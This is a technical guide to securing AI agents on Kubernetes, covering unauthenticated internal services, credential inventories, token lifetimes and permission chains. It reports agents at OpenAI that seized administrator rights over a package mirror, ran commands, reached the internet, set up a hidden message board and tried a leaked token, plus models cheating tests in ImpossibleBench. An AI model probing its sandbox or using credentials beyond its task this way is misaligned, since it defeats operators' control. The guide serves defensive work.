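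The administrative interface belongs on a network that agents can't reach. In June, agents that obtained administrator rights over OpenAI's mirror installed plugins that let them run commands on it. If the mirror had accepted administrative requests only from a separate network, those rights would have been useless from a sandbox, although a flaw that ran code inside the mirror could still have bypassed the restriction. Some products offer ordinary and administrative functions on the same port, so a company using them has to add a proxy that passes only the requests agents need. Allowing only listed requests is safer than blocking known bad ones, because new vulnerabilities can turn up. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions in early July, and agents soon found others. With this separation, administrators have to connect through a protected machine, and developers can no longer change the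 mirror's settings themselves.

The ticket agent's network policy already blocks its route to these helper services. For coding agents, restricting where the mirror can connect and moving its administrative interface are good places to start, because neither requires changes to the programs that install packages. Issuing separate credentials and dividing shared storage take longer, since every team has to change how it works.

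## Internal services that rely on being out of reach, and services that do not answer

In the example company, 30 of the 200 internal services answer any caller without a login, because their owners assumed that only trusted programs could connect. The ticket agent's network policy now blocks its routes to 29 of them. But a forgotten temporary policy could reopen those routes, and the services would then answer the agent without a login.

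### Services that accept any caller

Dashboards, job schedulers, caches and experiment trackers (which record the settings and results of model training) often rely on being out of reach for their security. A dashboard may reveal only how busy the machines are, but a cache that accepts writes lets a caller change the files that other programs receive. A job scheduler runs code for its callers, so anyone who can connect to it may gain the credentials and network routes of the machines that run the jobs.

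Some tools for building agents have no login by default. Microsoft gave two examples in May 2026: kagent, which runs agents on Kubernetes, and Microsoft's own AutoGen Studio. Neither is open to the internet by default, but that doesn't keep out a pod in the same cluster. kagent comes with an agent that manages the cluster. If the example company installed kagent with default settings, the ticket agent could ask that agent to start a privileged pod, which the ticket agent's own service account can't do.

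Microsoft also found that 15% of remote MCP servers allowed access to sensitive data and functions without a login. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to call tools. Some of these servers gave access to ticket systems, personnel systems and private code because they ran each tool with their own permissions instead of the caller's.

Even a service that only reports measurements can be a security risk. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* describes more than 2,000 servers, belonging to about 300 organisations, that exposed Nvidia's monitoring tool to the internet without a login. A flaw in the tool let anyone who connected crash it, which would have left operators unable to monitor their graphics processors.

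Owners are sometimes wrong about who can connect. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) reports that a scan by the security company Intruder found agent-building platforms on the public internet that their users clearly believed were internal. One, a Flowise installation, hid the values of its stored credentials from visitors. This did little to protect them, because a visitor could still have used the tools connected to those credentials.

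Most of these findings come from companies that sell security products. They cover services on the public internet, so they don't show how many services are open only inside a cluster, where an agent can find them but an outside scan can't.

### The exposed Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that runs Python programs across many machines, and AI teams often use it to train and run models. Its dashboard includes an interface that runs any code a caller submits. Ray's *Security* explains that this is deliberate, that anyone who can connect to the relevant ports can run code, and that operators must enforce isolation outside the Ray cluster.

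In November 2023, the public catalogue of software flaws listed the missing login as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, which develops Ray, disputed the entry because Ray was meant only for strictly controlled networks. Many security scanners ignore disputed entries, so many users got no warning.

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* that it had found hundreds of compromised Ray clusters. On most of them, attackers had installed software that mined cryptocurrency or had opened a reverse shell, a connection that let them run commands remotely. The machines held database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Oligo dates the first evidence to September 5, 2023, when a server used by the attackers began accepting connections, but the earliest mining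 program it found dates from February 2024.

The scale of the exposure is uncertain. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts, and Oligo told TechTarget that it had seen about 500 exposed addresses. One address can lead to a cluster of many machines, which may explain part of the gap between these counts and the "thousands" in Oligo's title.

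*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new group of attackers using the same weakness, and reports that the number of exposed servers had grown to more than 230,000 by November 2025. That count comes from Shodan, a search engine for machines on the internet. It includes decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. They describe the growth both as tenfold and as a rise from a few thousand, but these can't both be right. The number clearly rose, though nobody seems to know by how much.

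Anyscale had said in 2024 that it would add a login in version 2.11, which it expected that April. The login arrived in version 2.52.0, in November 2025, and users had to switch it on. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records an attempt to list the login being off by default as a separate flaw, but the entry was rejected based on Anyscale's security model. The original entry was still marked as disputed in August 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023).

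Anyscale has a point that a program built to run code isn't broken when it does so. But a service that relies on a network boundary is only as safe as everything inside that boundary. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, accepts on Anyscale's behalf that every host and service inside is in effect authorised to submit work. On a default Kubernetes cluster, that includes every team's pods, including any that run agents.

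Saglam describes a second flaw, which shows that even a boundary around a single machine can be too wide. Developers often run Ray on their own laptops, where it accepts connections only from the same machine. A malicious web page could make the developer's browser, which runs on that machine, send commands to Ray. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, but in August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting and gave federal agencies three days to act. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*, attackers can also use the flaw against Ray on neighbouring machines. Like the browser, the ticket agent runs inside the boundary and acts on text from outside.

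According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. The login is still a weak form of identity because every machine and client in a cluster uses the same token, which never expires. Ray can check that a caller holds the token, but not which program is calling. If one program leaks the token, the company has to replace it everywhere.

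### Checking each caller's identity

The usual remedy is to check every request, wherever it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), by Rose, Borchert, Mitchell and Connelly, sets out this approach. It is Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its principles, a request from inside the company's network has to meet the same security requirements as one from outside. The company grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with no more rights than the task needs.

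SP 800-207 uses one component to decide whether to allow a request and another to enforce the decision. Everything behind the enforcement point forms an "implicit trust zone", where programs trust each other without further checks. The publication compares this to an airport, where passengers who have passed the security checkpoint can walk to any gate, and recommends making the zone as small as possible. If the example company checks callers only at the edge of its cluster, the zone contains all 200 services, but putting a check in front of each service reduces every zone to a single service.

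Suppose the company adds such a check to its log store. A dashboard sends a query along with a short-lived token that proves its identity (a later section covers how to issue these). The enforcement point checks that the token's signature is valid, that it hasn't expired, and that it was meant for the log store. It then looks for a rule that lets this dashboard read these logs. The ticket agent could present an equally valid token, but no rule lets it read the logs, so the enforcement point refuses the request and logs the attempt. The rule is as important as the token, because a log store that accepted any valid identity would still answer all 300 service accounts.

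An identity check doesn't solve the confused-deputy problem from the first section. SP 800-207 warns that an attacker may get a software agent to do something the attacker isn't allowed to do.

### Changing the service or adding a proxy

The company can build the check into the service or put a proxy in front of it to authenticate callers. A proxy is usually quicker, and it works for software the company can't change. Ray's documentation and Oligo both recommend a proxy for Ray's dashboard.

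The proxy must be the only way to reach the service, or the agent can bypass it by connecting directly to the service's pod. The simplest way to ensure this is to run the proxy in the same pod as the service and have the service accept connections only from within that pod. Otherwise, the company needs an inbound network policy that lets only the proxy connect to the service.

A proxy can't interpret a request as fully as the service can. For example, it can let a team read from the log store but may not be able to parse a query well enough to limit the team to its own namespace. Some log stores solve this by reading the team's name from a field that the proxy adds to each request. The proxy must then delete any copy of the field the caller supplied, or the caller could claim to be another team.

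Building the check into the service allows finer rules, such as letting the ticket agent read a ticket's text but not the customer's address. It takes more work, and every caller has to change at about the same time. In Ray, for example, a cluster that requires a token refuses any client without one. This is safe, but a company that upgrades before distributing the token will stop its own jobs. The two methods can also conflict. According to Ray's documentation, when a cluster's login is switched off, key parts of it reject any request that carries a standard login header, so a proxy that adds one has to remove it before forwarding the request.

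Finer access rules are of little use for a job scheduler, because anyone who can submit a job can run any code. Ray doesn't isolate jobs within a cluster, and according to its documentation, users should run separate clusters for work that needs isolation. A proxy that controls who may submit jobs is therefore enough for the scheduler. The log store serves all 25 teams, so it needs a check that takes namespaces into account.

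Of the 29 open services that the ticket agent doesn't need, the company should start with those that run code for callers, such as the build service. Services that accept writes come next, then those that hold sensitive data, such as the log store. Name lookup can stay open because nearly every pod needs it. The network policies should stay in place throughout, because a login can have flaws, and Ray's documentation describes its token as an addition to network isolation, not a replacement.

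### What a failed connection proves

A service may also seem out of reach because it doesn't answer. The table lists common causes on a Kubernetes cluster, though the details vary between network plugins.

| Cause | What the caller usually sees | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| A policy blocks the route | A timeout, or with some plugins a refusal | Little by itself, because a machine that is switched off looks the same |
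| The name exists, but no copy of the service is running | A successful name lookup, then a refusal or a timeout | Only that no copy is ready at the moment |
| Someone has deleted the name | An error saying that the name doesn't exist | That the name is gone; the pods may still accept connections at their own addresses |
| The name points to an address that now belongs to something else | A connection to the wrong program, a refusal or a certificate error | Nothing about the old service |
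| The program has stopped, but its machine is running | An immediate refusal | Usually that the route to the machine is open |
| The port is wrong | A refusal at a pod's own address, often a timeout at a service's virtual address | Nothing about the right port |

None of these results shows that the agent is isolated from the service. If a program has crashed, Kubernetes normally restarts it, sometimes within seconds. A team that stopped a service for the weekend will start it again on Monday. Even a deleted service name can return when someone reruns an old installation script.

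On July 6, 2026, shortly after OpenAI had rebuilt its package mirror, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through it, and the mirror rejected each request. About 35 hours later, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet through the same mirror. A tester who had seen the earlier failures might have concluded that the route was closed.

To find out whether a policy caused a failure, the team can run the same test at the same time from a pod that should have access. If that pod connects and the agent's pod doesn't, the service is running and something is blocking the agent. If both fail, the team can't tell from the test whether the agent is isolated.

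Suppose the example company tests the 196 services that the ticket agent doesn't need. All 196 connections from the agent's pod fail, but permitted pods can connect to only 184 of the services. The test is evidence that the block works for only those 184, so reporting "196 of 196 blocked" would overstate the result. The other 12 may have been down, so the company should check which policies apply to them and test them again when they are running.

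### Old names that someone else can claim

An outdated address is most dangerous when a service does answer. Suppose the ticket agent's configuration still contains the address and password of a search index that its owners deleted last year. Anyone allowed to create services in that index's namespace can reuse its name. If a colleague does so for a test, the agent may send the new service the text of tickets and the old password, and neither team would see an error.

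Numeric addresses carry the same risk. Kubernetes can give a deleted service's virtual address to a new service. The environment variables that record service addresses don't change while a container runs, so a long-lived agent may hold an address that now belongs to another team. Restarting the agent refreshes the variables, and setting `enableServiceLinks` to `false` in the pod spec removes most of them. Cloud providers also reuse public addresses. If the company releases one but leaves a DNS name pointing to it, the next customer to get that address may receive the company's traffic.

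A short service name can resolve to a host outside the cluster. If a pod looks up `tracker.dev`, meaning the service `tracker` in the namespace `dev`, the resolver normally tries names inside the cluster first. If someone has deleted the service, the resolver may then try `tracker.dev` as a public internet name, and anyone can register names under the public domain `.dev`. Writing the full internal name with a dot at the end prevents this.

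When the company retires a service, it should first remove the name from callers' configuration, then delete the name, and release the address last. If it releases the address first, callers may spend days sending requests to whoever gets it next. Callers should also verify the server's identity before they send anything. An ordinary web certificate may not be enough, because whoever now controls a public name can usually get a valid certificate for it. A certificate tied to the service's own account is better, because a new service with the old name wouldn't have it.

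### How agents respond when something is missing

OpenAI's report describes several agents that looked for another way when something they needed was missing. In a training run on May 8, 2026, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. After long reasoning, it tried unsuccessfully to make the package mirror fetch what it needed.

Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload the file, and that note became the first post on the agents' improvised message board. The next day, a third agent looked for the same file. It had some internet access, and when public searches failed, it tried a Hugging Face token that someone had exposed online. All three agents seem to have been trying to finish ordinary tasks unrelated to hacking.

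Agents also responded this way to missing functions. One training task required a social media post with a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full rights over the machine and used them to change the time. Training rewarded the result, which can make such behaviour more likely.

OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning from training and found that the models probed their surroundings especially often when expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. This behaviour became more frequent as one training run progressed.

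The July evaluation showed a related pattern. The 198 never-solved tasks were only 22% of the 898, but 93% of those discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This ratio doesn't measure the effect of a missing resource, because an unsolved task may be impossible or just very hard. Agents also spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. Giving the same agent the same task with and without a working tool would separate these causes, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe such an experiment. The evidence also comes from OpenAI's own review of its research models, so it is a weak guide to commercial models in ordinary jobs.

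There is little independent evidence on how models respond to missing resources. The closest may be *ImpossibleBench* (2025), in which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated. Giving them an explicit way to stop and flag the problem to a person reduced the cheating, considerably for some models. The models were cheating on tests, not searching a network, so the result may not fully carry over. But it suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's research models, and that giving models a permitted way to stop can help.

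### Giving the agent less reason to look elsewhere

The company can remove dead addresses from everything the agent reads, including its instructions, list of tools, environment variables and internal documentation. Name-lookup logs can help find these addresses, since repeated requests for a name that doesn't exist usually point to an outdated setting. Before a task starts, a script can also check that the files and services the task needs are available. At OpenAI, such a check might have caught the unreachable spreadsheet links and the missing protein file.

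When the agent requests something it isn't allowed to use, it should get a clear refusal instead of a timeout. A timeout looks like a temporary fault, so the agent has reason to retry or try something else. Standard network policies can't send explanations, but the gateway or program that runs the agent's tools can. It might reply that the agent isn't allowed to use the log store, that retrying won't help, and that it should report the problem if it can't continue. An explicit refusal does confirm that the log store exists. That seems a minor drawback in a cluster where any pod can look up its name, and the network policy still blocks the route if the agent ignores the message.

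Before version 2.61, a Ray client without the right token kept retrying and then reported a general connection error. From 2.61, it stops at once and shows an error with instructions to run a command on the cluster's main machine and copy the token from there. These instructions help a developer, but an agent may follow them and fetch a credential that nobody meant it to have. An error message for an agent should name the person or tool to report to, and leave out how to get access.

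The agent also needs a permitted way to stop. The support team could give the ticket agent a tool that records what is missing and moves the ticket to a queue for a person. The surrounding program has to treat this as a proper end to the task and not restart the agent with an instruction to try harder. A limit on time or steps also helps, given OpenAI's finding about long reasoning.

If the company receives 2,400 tickets a day and the agent stops when the search index fails, a one-hour outage will leave about 100 tickets waiting for a person. The team could pause the agent after the first few reports and restart it once the index is back, which would delay those tickets but save most of the manual work. Some agents may also give up on tasks they could have finished, so the team should review a sample of the reports.

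## Finding every credential the agent can use

In the example company, 167 services that the ticket agent doesn't need require a login, but this keeps the agent out only as long as it can't find a credential that works. The support team therefore has to list every credential the agent can read, or use through another program, and work out what each one allows.

### Where to look

The search should start in the running pod, because Kubernetes adds credentials that the pod's description doesn't mention. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the API server normally gives every container in a new pod a service-account token, stored in `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount`. This includes small helper containers that only forward logs. A team can stop this by setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to `false` in the pod's description, but should still check the running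 pod, since the description can also request a token explicitly.

If an engineer types a password directly into an environment variable in the pod's description, anyone allowed to read the description can read the password. In the example company, the hurried binding for the monitoring tool gave all 300 service accounts that permission. Taking the value from a Secret keeps the password out of the description, but every program in the container can usually still read it.

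Attackers look in these places too. In December 2025, React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, let them run commands inside containers. *Understanding Current Threats to Kubernetes Environments* (April 2026), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the attackers collected service-account tokens from files and cloud credentials from environment variables. The first attacks on cloud services came within two days of the flaw's disclosure.

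Kubernetes can also place Secrets in a container as files. The API returns their values in Base64, which looks scrambled but which anyone can decode. Microsoft showed that a caller could get a model provider's keys from kagent's Secrets just by talking to its agent.

Configuration files may be in the container image, on shared volumes or in home directories. A file deleted during an image build can survive in an earlier layer. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes malware that used the language-model tool on a developer's machine to list log, configuration, environment and backup files. A defender can search the same kinds of file first. Scanning software finds keys with a recognisable format but often misses ordinary passwords.

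The agent's tools may hold credentials that the agent can use but not read. For example, if the ticket system's tool has a key that can close any customer's ticket and offers that function, the agent can close any customer's ticket. The team should record both what the key allows and what the tool offers, because a flaw in the tool could let the agent do things that the key allows but the tool doesn't offer.

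The remaining places to check are the stores the agent may read, such as logs, code repositories and shared folders. For the ticket agent, the most likely place is the search index of past tickets, because customers sometimes paste passwords into support requests. The agent needs the index, so the company can't block access to it, but the company can mask anything that looks like a credential before adding a ticket. Podala Narasimha notes that agents increasingly keep a memory between sessions, so a password from one ticket could turn up while the agent is handling another. A pod that can connect to the metadata service can also use its node's credentials, as described earlier.

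### The two kinds of Kubernetes token

A service-account token is signed text that names the account. The older kind, which Kubernetes stores in a Secret, never expires. Anyone with a copy can use it from any machine that can connect to the API server, until someone deletes the Secret or the account.

*KEP-1205*, the Kubernetes design proposal for the newer tokens, describes another weakness of the older ones: they did not specify an audience, meaning the service that should accept them. If the ticket agent sent such a token to the log store to prove its identity, the log store could use it to impersonate the ticket agent to the API server.

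Kubernetes ties the newer kind to three things:

- **A pod.** The API server rejects the token once the pod no longer exists. If deletion is under way but unfinished, it rejects the token from 60 seconds after the scheduled deletion time.
- **An audience.** For the automatic token this is the API server, so other services should refuse it.
- **A time.** The default is one hour, and the kubelet fetches a new token before the old one expires.

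The API server checks that the pod tied to a token still exists, but not that the request came from that pod, so a copied token works from elsewhere while the pod is running. Kubernetes has no specific way to cancel one of these tokens early, and recommends deleting the pod. Even after the pod is deleted, a service that checks the token's signature and dates without also checking with the API server that the pod exists will accept the token until it expires.

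The change took several versions, according to Kubernetes and D2iQ's *Service Account Tokens in Kubernetes v1.24*.

| Kubernetes version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.20 and earlier | Pods get a token without an expiry by default |
| 1.21 | New pods get the newer kind by default, as a beta feature |
| 1.22 | The feature becomes stable |
| 1.24 | Kubernetes stops creating an older-style token for each new account |
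| 1.29 | Kubernetes starts invalidating automatically created older tokens after a year without use |
| 1.32 | Naming the pod's node in the newer tokens becomes a stable feature |

In Kubernetes 1.21 through 1.23, pods used the newer tokens, but Kubernetes still created an older one for every account. *KEP-2799* gives this duplication as the reason to stop creating the older tokens. If the example company created its 300 accounts on version 1.23, it got 300 tokens that never expire and that its pods didn't need.

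Even after an upgrade, people can still manually create tokens that don't expire. The automatic clean-up, which a later section covers, doesn't remove these tokens. The team should therefore list every Secret of the type `kubernetes.io/service-account-token`, whatever version the cluster runs.

### How long a "one-hour" token really works

The API server may accept a nominally one-hour token for much longer. Its `--service-account-extend-token-expiration` setting, which is on by default, extends automatically supplied tokens to as much as a year, according to the documentation for Gardener, a system for managing many clusters.

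The extension exists because some older programs read their token at startup and never read the replacement. Jenkins' bug report *BoundServiceAccountTokenVolume* describes pods running Jenkins, a system for building and testing software, that didn't pick up new tokens on Amazon's EKS, so somebody had to kill them every 90 days.

Suppose the ticket agent's pod runs for 60 days and someone copies its token on the first day. With the extension, the copy works until the company deletes the pod, rather than expiring after an hour.

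Service account token lifetimes vary between managed Kubernetes services. AWS gives 90 days for EKS, while Huawei Cloud's *Service Account Token Security Improvement* gives one year for its own service. Published figures for Google's GKE and Microsoft's AKS are hard to find, so a team using either should inspect a token from its own pod. The token contains its issue time (`iat`) and expiry time (`exp`), both in seconds. A difference of about 3,600 means an hour, and one of about 31.5 million means a year.

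On EKS, a service account token can stop working before the expiry date written in it. In the forum thread *Wrong "exp" date in projected serviceaccount token*, a user apparently on EKS found an expiry date a year away, but Amazon's servers reject tokens after 90 days.

A checklist from the security company Tenable recommends switching the extension off, warning that it overrides other limits on token lifetime. A company that runs its own control plane can do this once it has checked that its programs reread their tokens.

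Customers of managed services usually can't change the setting, but they may be able to work around it. The user in the forum thread got a one-year token only when requesting the default duration of 3,607 seconds. Any other value, such as 3,600, produced a token that expired on time. A team could switch off the automatic token, request one with a different duration, and check when it expires, since the workaround is based on one user's observation.

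### Effective permissions

After listing the credentials, the team has to work out how much damage each one could do. For a service account, it starts by finding all the roles the account holds. Kubernetes puts every service account in three groups: all service accounts, all service accounts in its namespace, and all logged-in callers. The team therefore has to look for bindings to the account and to each of these groups. If it searched only for the ticket agent's account, it would miss the monitoring tool's binding.

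Some rights also lead to others.

| Right | What it can lead to |
|---|---|
| Reading or listing Secrets | Every password, key and older-style token in them |
| Creating pods, or objects that create pods | The rights of any service account in the namespace, and the Secrets there |
| Running commands in existing pods | The tokens and files in those pods |
| Issuing tokens for service accounts | The rights of those accounts |
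| Impersonating others | The rights of whichever users, groups or accounts the rule allows |
| Changing roles or bindings | New rights, though Kubernetes normally lets an account grant only rights it already has |

The limit on granting rights doesn't apply if the account also has the `escalate` or `bind` permission. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents' roles exclude access to Secrets and role objects, running commands in pods, and issuing tokens. He allows a narrow form of impersonation, in which an agent working for a person sends requests under that person's identity. The API server then applies the person's permissions, and the audit log records both names. The rule has to list whom the agent may impersonate, because otherwise the agent could act as an administrator.

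The calculation works like the earlier one for network reach. Let *G*(*i*) be the rights that identity *i* has from its own roles, and *O*(*i*) the other identities it can obtain with those rights. The team starts with *T*₀ = {*a*}, where *a* is the agent's account. In each round, the team forms *T*ₙ₊₁ by adding *O*(*i*) to *T*ₙ for every *i* in *T*ₙ, and stops when a round adds nothing. The agent's effective permissions are the union of *G*(*i*) over every identity *i* in the final set.

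The result can overstate the danger because other controls may block a step. For example, a rule might reject new pods that use an administrator's account. The result can also understate the danger if the team hasn't opened each Secret to see what it contains.

### From one Secret to another team's namespace

Suppose an earlier version of the ticket agent fetched its settings through the API server, and the agent's account still has permission to read the Secret `ticket-settings` in the `support` namespace. Two years ago, an engineer copied a deployment account's token into the same Secret. That account can install programs in both the `support` and `billing` namespaces, because one team used to run both.

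| Identity | Right it has | What it gains | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent | Read `ticket-settings` | The deployment account's token | Remove the unused right, and revoke the token |
| Deployment account | Create pods in `support` and `billing` | Any service account in either namespace | Use a separate deployment account for each namespace |
| `billing-admin` | Administer `billing` | Control of the billing team's programs and Secrets | Give the account only the rights its job needs |

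The 25 namespaces hold 300 accounts, an average of 12 each. If these two namespaces are typical, the number of identities the agent can use grows from 1 to 2 and then to 24. A reviewer who read only the ticket agent's role would see permission to read a single Secret.

The agent's network policy blocks its route to the API server, so it can't currently use this chain from its own pod. The chain still needs to be removed, because a temporary policy that someone forgets to remove could reopen the route, and the deployment account's token also works from other machines. At Hugging Face, one worker's permission to read a connector's Secret similarly led to administrator-level access in other clusters.

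### From a service account to a cloud role

An agent's access can extend outside the cluster. A company can link a service account to permissions in its cloud account so that a pod can, for example, use cloud storage without a stored key. According to Google Cloud, a cloud policy on GKE can grant access to a workload, a Kubernetes service account or a whole namespace. If the policy grants access to a namespace, every service account there gets it, including the default one.

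These grants are in the cloud provider's policies, so a list of Kubernetes roles doesn't show them. Suppose an account in `billing` is linked to a cloud role that can read every customer's invoices. Anyone who can create pods in `billing` can start one under that account and read the invoices too. The ticket agent's effective permissions therefore include read access to the invoices, even though no cloud policy mentions the agent. The team has to search the cloud policies for every account and namespace in the final set.

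Cloud roles can also lead to other roles. Google Cloud describes a 2025 breach that began when malware stole a developer's token for the code-hosting site GitHub. From there, the attackers reached a deployment role on Amazon's cloud. The role's credentials were temporary, but that didn't stop the attackers, because the role was allowed to create new roles and they used it to create an administrator. The whole sequence took less than 72 hours. Removing the right to create roles would at least have delayed it.

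### Evidence of over-privileged accounts

Software sometimes comes with more permissions than it needs. In May 2026, Microsoft reported that the official Kubernetes package for Mage AI, a platform for building data and AI pipelines, exposed a web page to the internet where anyone could run commands without logging in. Those commands ran under a service account whose roles effectively made it an administrator of the whole cluster. Attackers exploited this in real deployments. Mage AI now requires a login by default, but Microsoft mentions no change to the account's roles, so anyone who installs the software should check them.

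kagent is a different case, because Microsoft criticised its missing login and didn't describe its account as an administrator's. Still, an account that can start privileged pods must have considerable rights. Microsoft drew on anonymised data from customers of its security product, and didn't say how many installations of either program it saw.

Operators, which are programs that install and manage other software on a cluster, often need rights in many namespaces. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) warns that attackers may use an operator's rights across namespaces by sending it forged requests, which is another case of the confused-deputy problem.

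*OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026) presents a Unit 42 tool that uses a language model to compare an operator's documented functions with the rights it gets. The tool examines operators installed on a cluster and those in OperatorHub, a public catalogue, where it found abandoned software with excessive rights. A high score from the tool justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a fault, since documentation can leave out a legitimate need.

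The tool also found a flaw in IBM's Turbonomic, which manages computing resources. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6389* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, says versions 8.16.0 to 8.17.6 of one component could read every Secret in the cluster, and rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. In the example company, an attacker who stole that component's token could read the Secrets of all 25 namespaces.

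Estimates of how often attackers steal tokens are less certain. Unit 42 saw suspicious activity that might have been token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. It doesn't say how many environments it monitored or how many thefts it confirmed, so 22% is better read as the rate of suspected theft.

Unit 42 also reports a 282% rise in Kubernetes alerts related to token theft, from 122,465 in 2024 to 467,658 in 2025. But 275,210 of the 2025 alerts came in December, mostly because of React2Shell. The rise for January to November was 70%, from 113,176 in 2024 to 192,448 in 2025. The 50 customers with the most alerts produced 97.6% of the 2025 total, so the increase is weak evidence about a typical cluster.

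In mid-2025, attackers took over the workstation of a developer at a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Unit 42, they used the developer's open cloud session to start a pod in the production cluster, and through it got the token of a service account belonging to the deployment system. The token let them read Secrets and act in many namespaces, and with that access they reached the exchange's cloud systems and stole millions.

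Google Cloud describes a very similar theft from a cryptocurrency company in 2025. It may be the same case, though neither publisher says so. In Google's account, the attackers changed the deployment system's configuration so that it printed service-account tokens in its logs. They also installed a backdoor, partly to keep their access after the stolen token expired. They later found a database password in a pod's environment variables and used it to reset the logins of several valuable customer accounts.

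A deployment system has to create pods, so its account will be powerful even if it is set up carefully. The example company could limit the damage by using 25 deployment accounts, one for each namespace, so that one stolen token would normally give access to only one namespace. It would have to store the 25 tokens separately, or an attacker could take them all at once.

Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Google all sell security products and recommend them in their reports, which is a reason for caution about the percentages. The individual faults they describe are easier to trust because a team can check its own cluster for the same roles.

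### A record for each credential

The team should keep one record per credential, with six fields. The holder is every place that has a copy, and the owner is the person or team who can decide to withdraw it. The purpose should name a current task, because an entry like "needed by the agent" is too vague to check later. The rights should include the effective permissions. The expiry should be the date the credential actually stops working, and the last use shows whether anything still depends on it.

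The table shows records for two of the tokens in the example, assuming that the cluster runs on EKS.

| Field | Ticket agent's automatic token | Deployment account's token |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The agent's pod | Its original Secret, and the copy in `ticket-settings` |
| Owner | Support team | Nobody at present |
| Purpose | None, since the agent no longer calls the API server | Installing programs in `support` and `billing` |
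| Rights | Directly, reading one Secret and all pod descriptions; effectively, administering `billing` | Directly, creating pods in two namespaces; effectively, administering `billing` |
| Expiry | Nominally one hour, in practice up to 90 days | None |
| Last use | None in the audit log | Yesterday |

For older-style tokens, Kubernetes records the date of last use in a label on the original Secret. The label doesn't show which copy was used, so the deployment account's token may look fine because the deployment system uses it every day. For newer tokens, the team has to search the API server's audit log, where each token has its own identifier. Unit 42 warns that some badly configured clusters keep no audit log, and in that case the team should record the last use as "unknown", not "never". For database passwords and outside keys, the team has to get the date of last use from the service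 that accepts them.

The inventory should list each credential by name or identifier and never contain the credential itself. Otherwise, anyone who can read the inventory can use every credential in it.

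## Replacing standing credentials with short-lived ones

In the example company's inventory, the deployment account's token has no owner and never expires. The company can revoke it, but the deployment system will still need a way to log in, and a new permanent token would bring the problem back. It would be safer for the system to fetch a credential when it needs one and for that credential to expire within an hour or so.

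### What a stolen key cost METR

A stolen standing key can keep working for weeks, as it did in a theft that METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine. The researcher had put the agents' dashboard on the internet behind a Google login, but a flaw in the dashboard's AI-written code silently disabled the login. An attacker found the dashboard and asked an agent for the key to its model provider, and the agent revealed it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given to METR for free.

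The key gave access only to public models, and investigators found no sign that the attacker got anything else. Staff didn't notice the extra use because they often run very large evaluations and were used to seeing spurious errors about usage limits. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill arrived, and keys of that kind couldn't have a spending limit at the time.

Suppose instead that a thief copies a token with a lifetime of *L* at a random moment. The time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*, so it averages *L*/2, or 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Three weeks is 504 hours, about 1,000 times as long. If the attacker used credits at a steady rate, they used about $1,190 an hour, so half an hour would have cost about $600.

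The real average is somewhat higher because platforms replace tokens early. If a platform replaces a one-hour token after 48 minutes, a stolen copy has between 12 and 60 minutes left, or 36 on average. Thieves can also spend faster. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes thieves who ran up the larger bill in two days, about $1,700 an hour. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* reports Unit 42's finding that criminals feed stolen AI keys into resale services within minutes, so even a short-lived credential can be worth stealing.

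Short lifetimes make it harder to stockpile and sell stolen credentials. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, Google's researchers found a criminal server holding more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for AI services. Such secrets are valuable only while they work, and most one-hour tokens would expire before anyone could sell them.

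The $600 estimate applies to a thief who leaves with one copy of the key and can't return. At METR, the attacker also added a login key to the researcher's machine. If the machine had fetched a new model key every hour, the attacker could have read each new one until someone shut the machine down.

### How a pod gets a credential without storing one

Before a pod can use a password to prove its identity, someone has to give it the password. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform confirm the pod's identity. Kubernetes started the pod and has a record of its namespace and service account, so it can sign a statement containing both. An issuer checks the statement and returns a credential that expires soon.

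Cloud providers call this arrangement federation. Suppose the node's cloud role can read a storage bucket because one of the example company's pods needs it. To give only that pod access, an administrator creates a service account for it and a cloud role that can only read the bucket, then records in the cloud account that the service account may use the role. The exchange then works as follows:

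1. Kubernetes gives the pod a signed service-account token whose audience is the cloud provider's token service.
2. The cloud software in the pod sends the token to that service.
3. The token service checks the signature against the cluster's public key, checks the expiry and audience, and looks for a record that links the account to the role.
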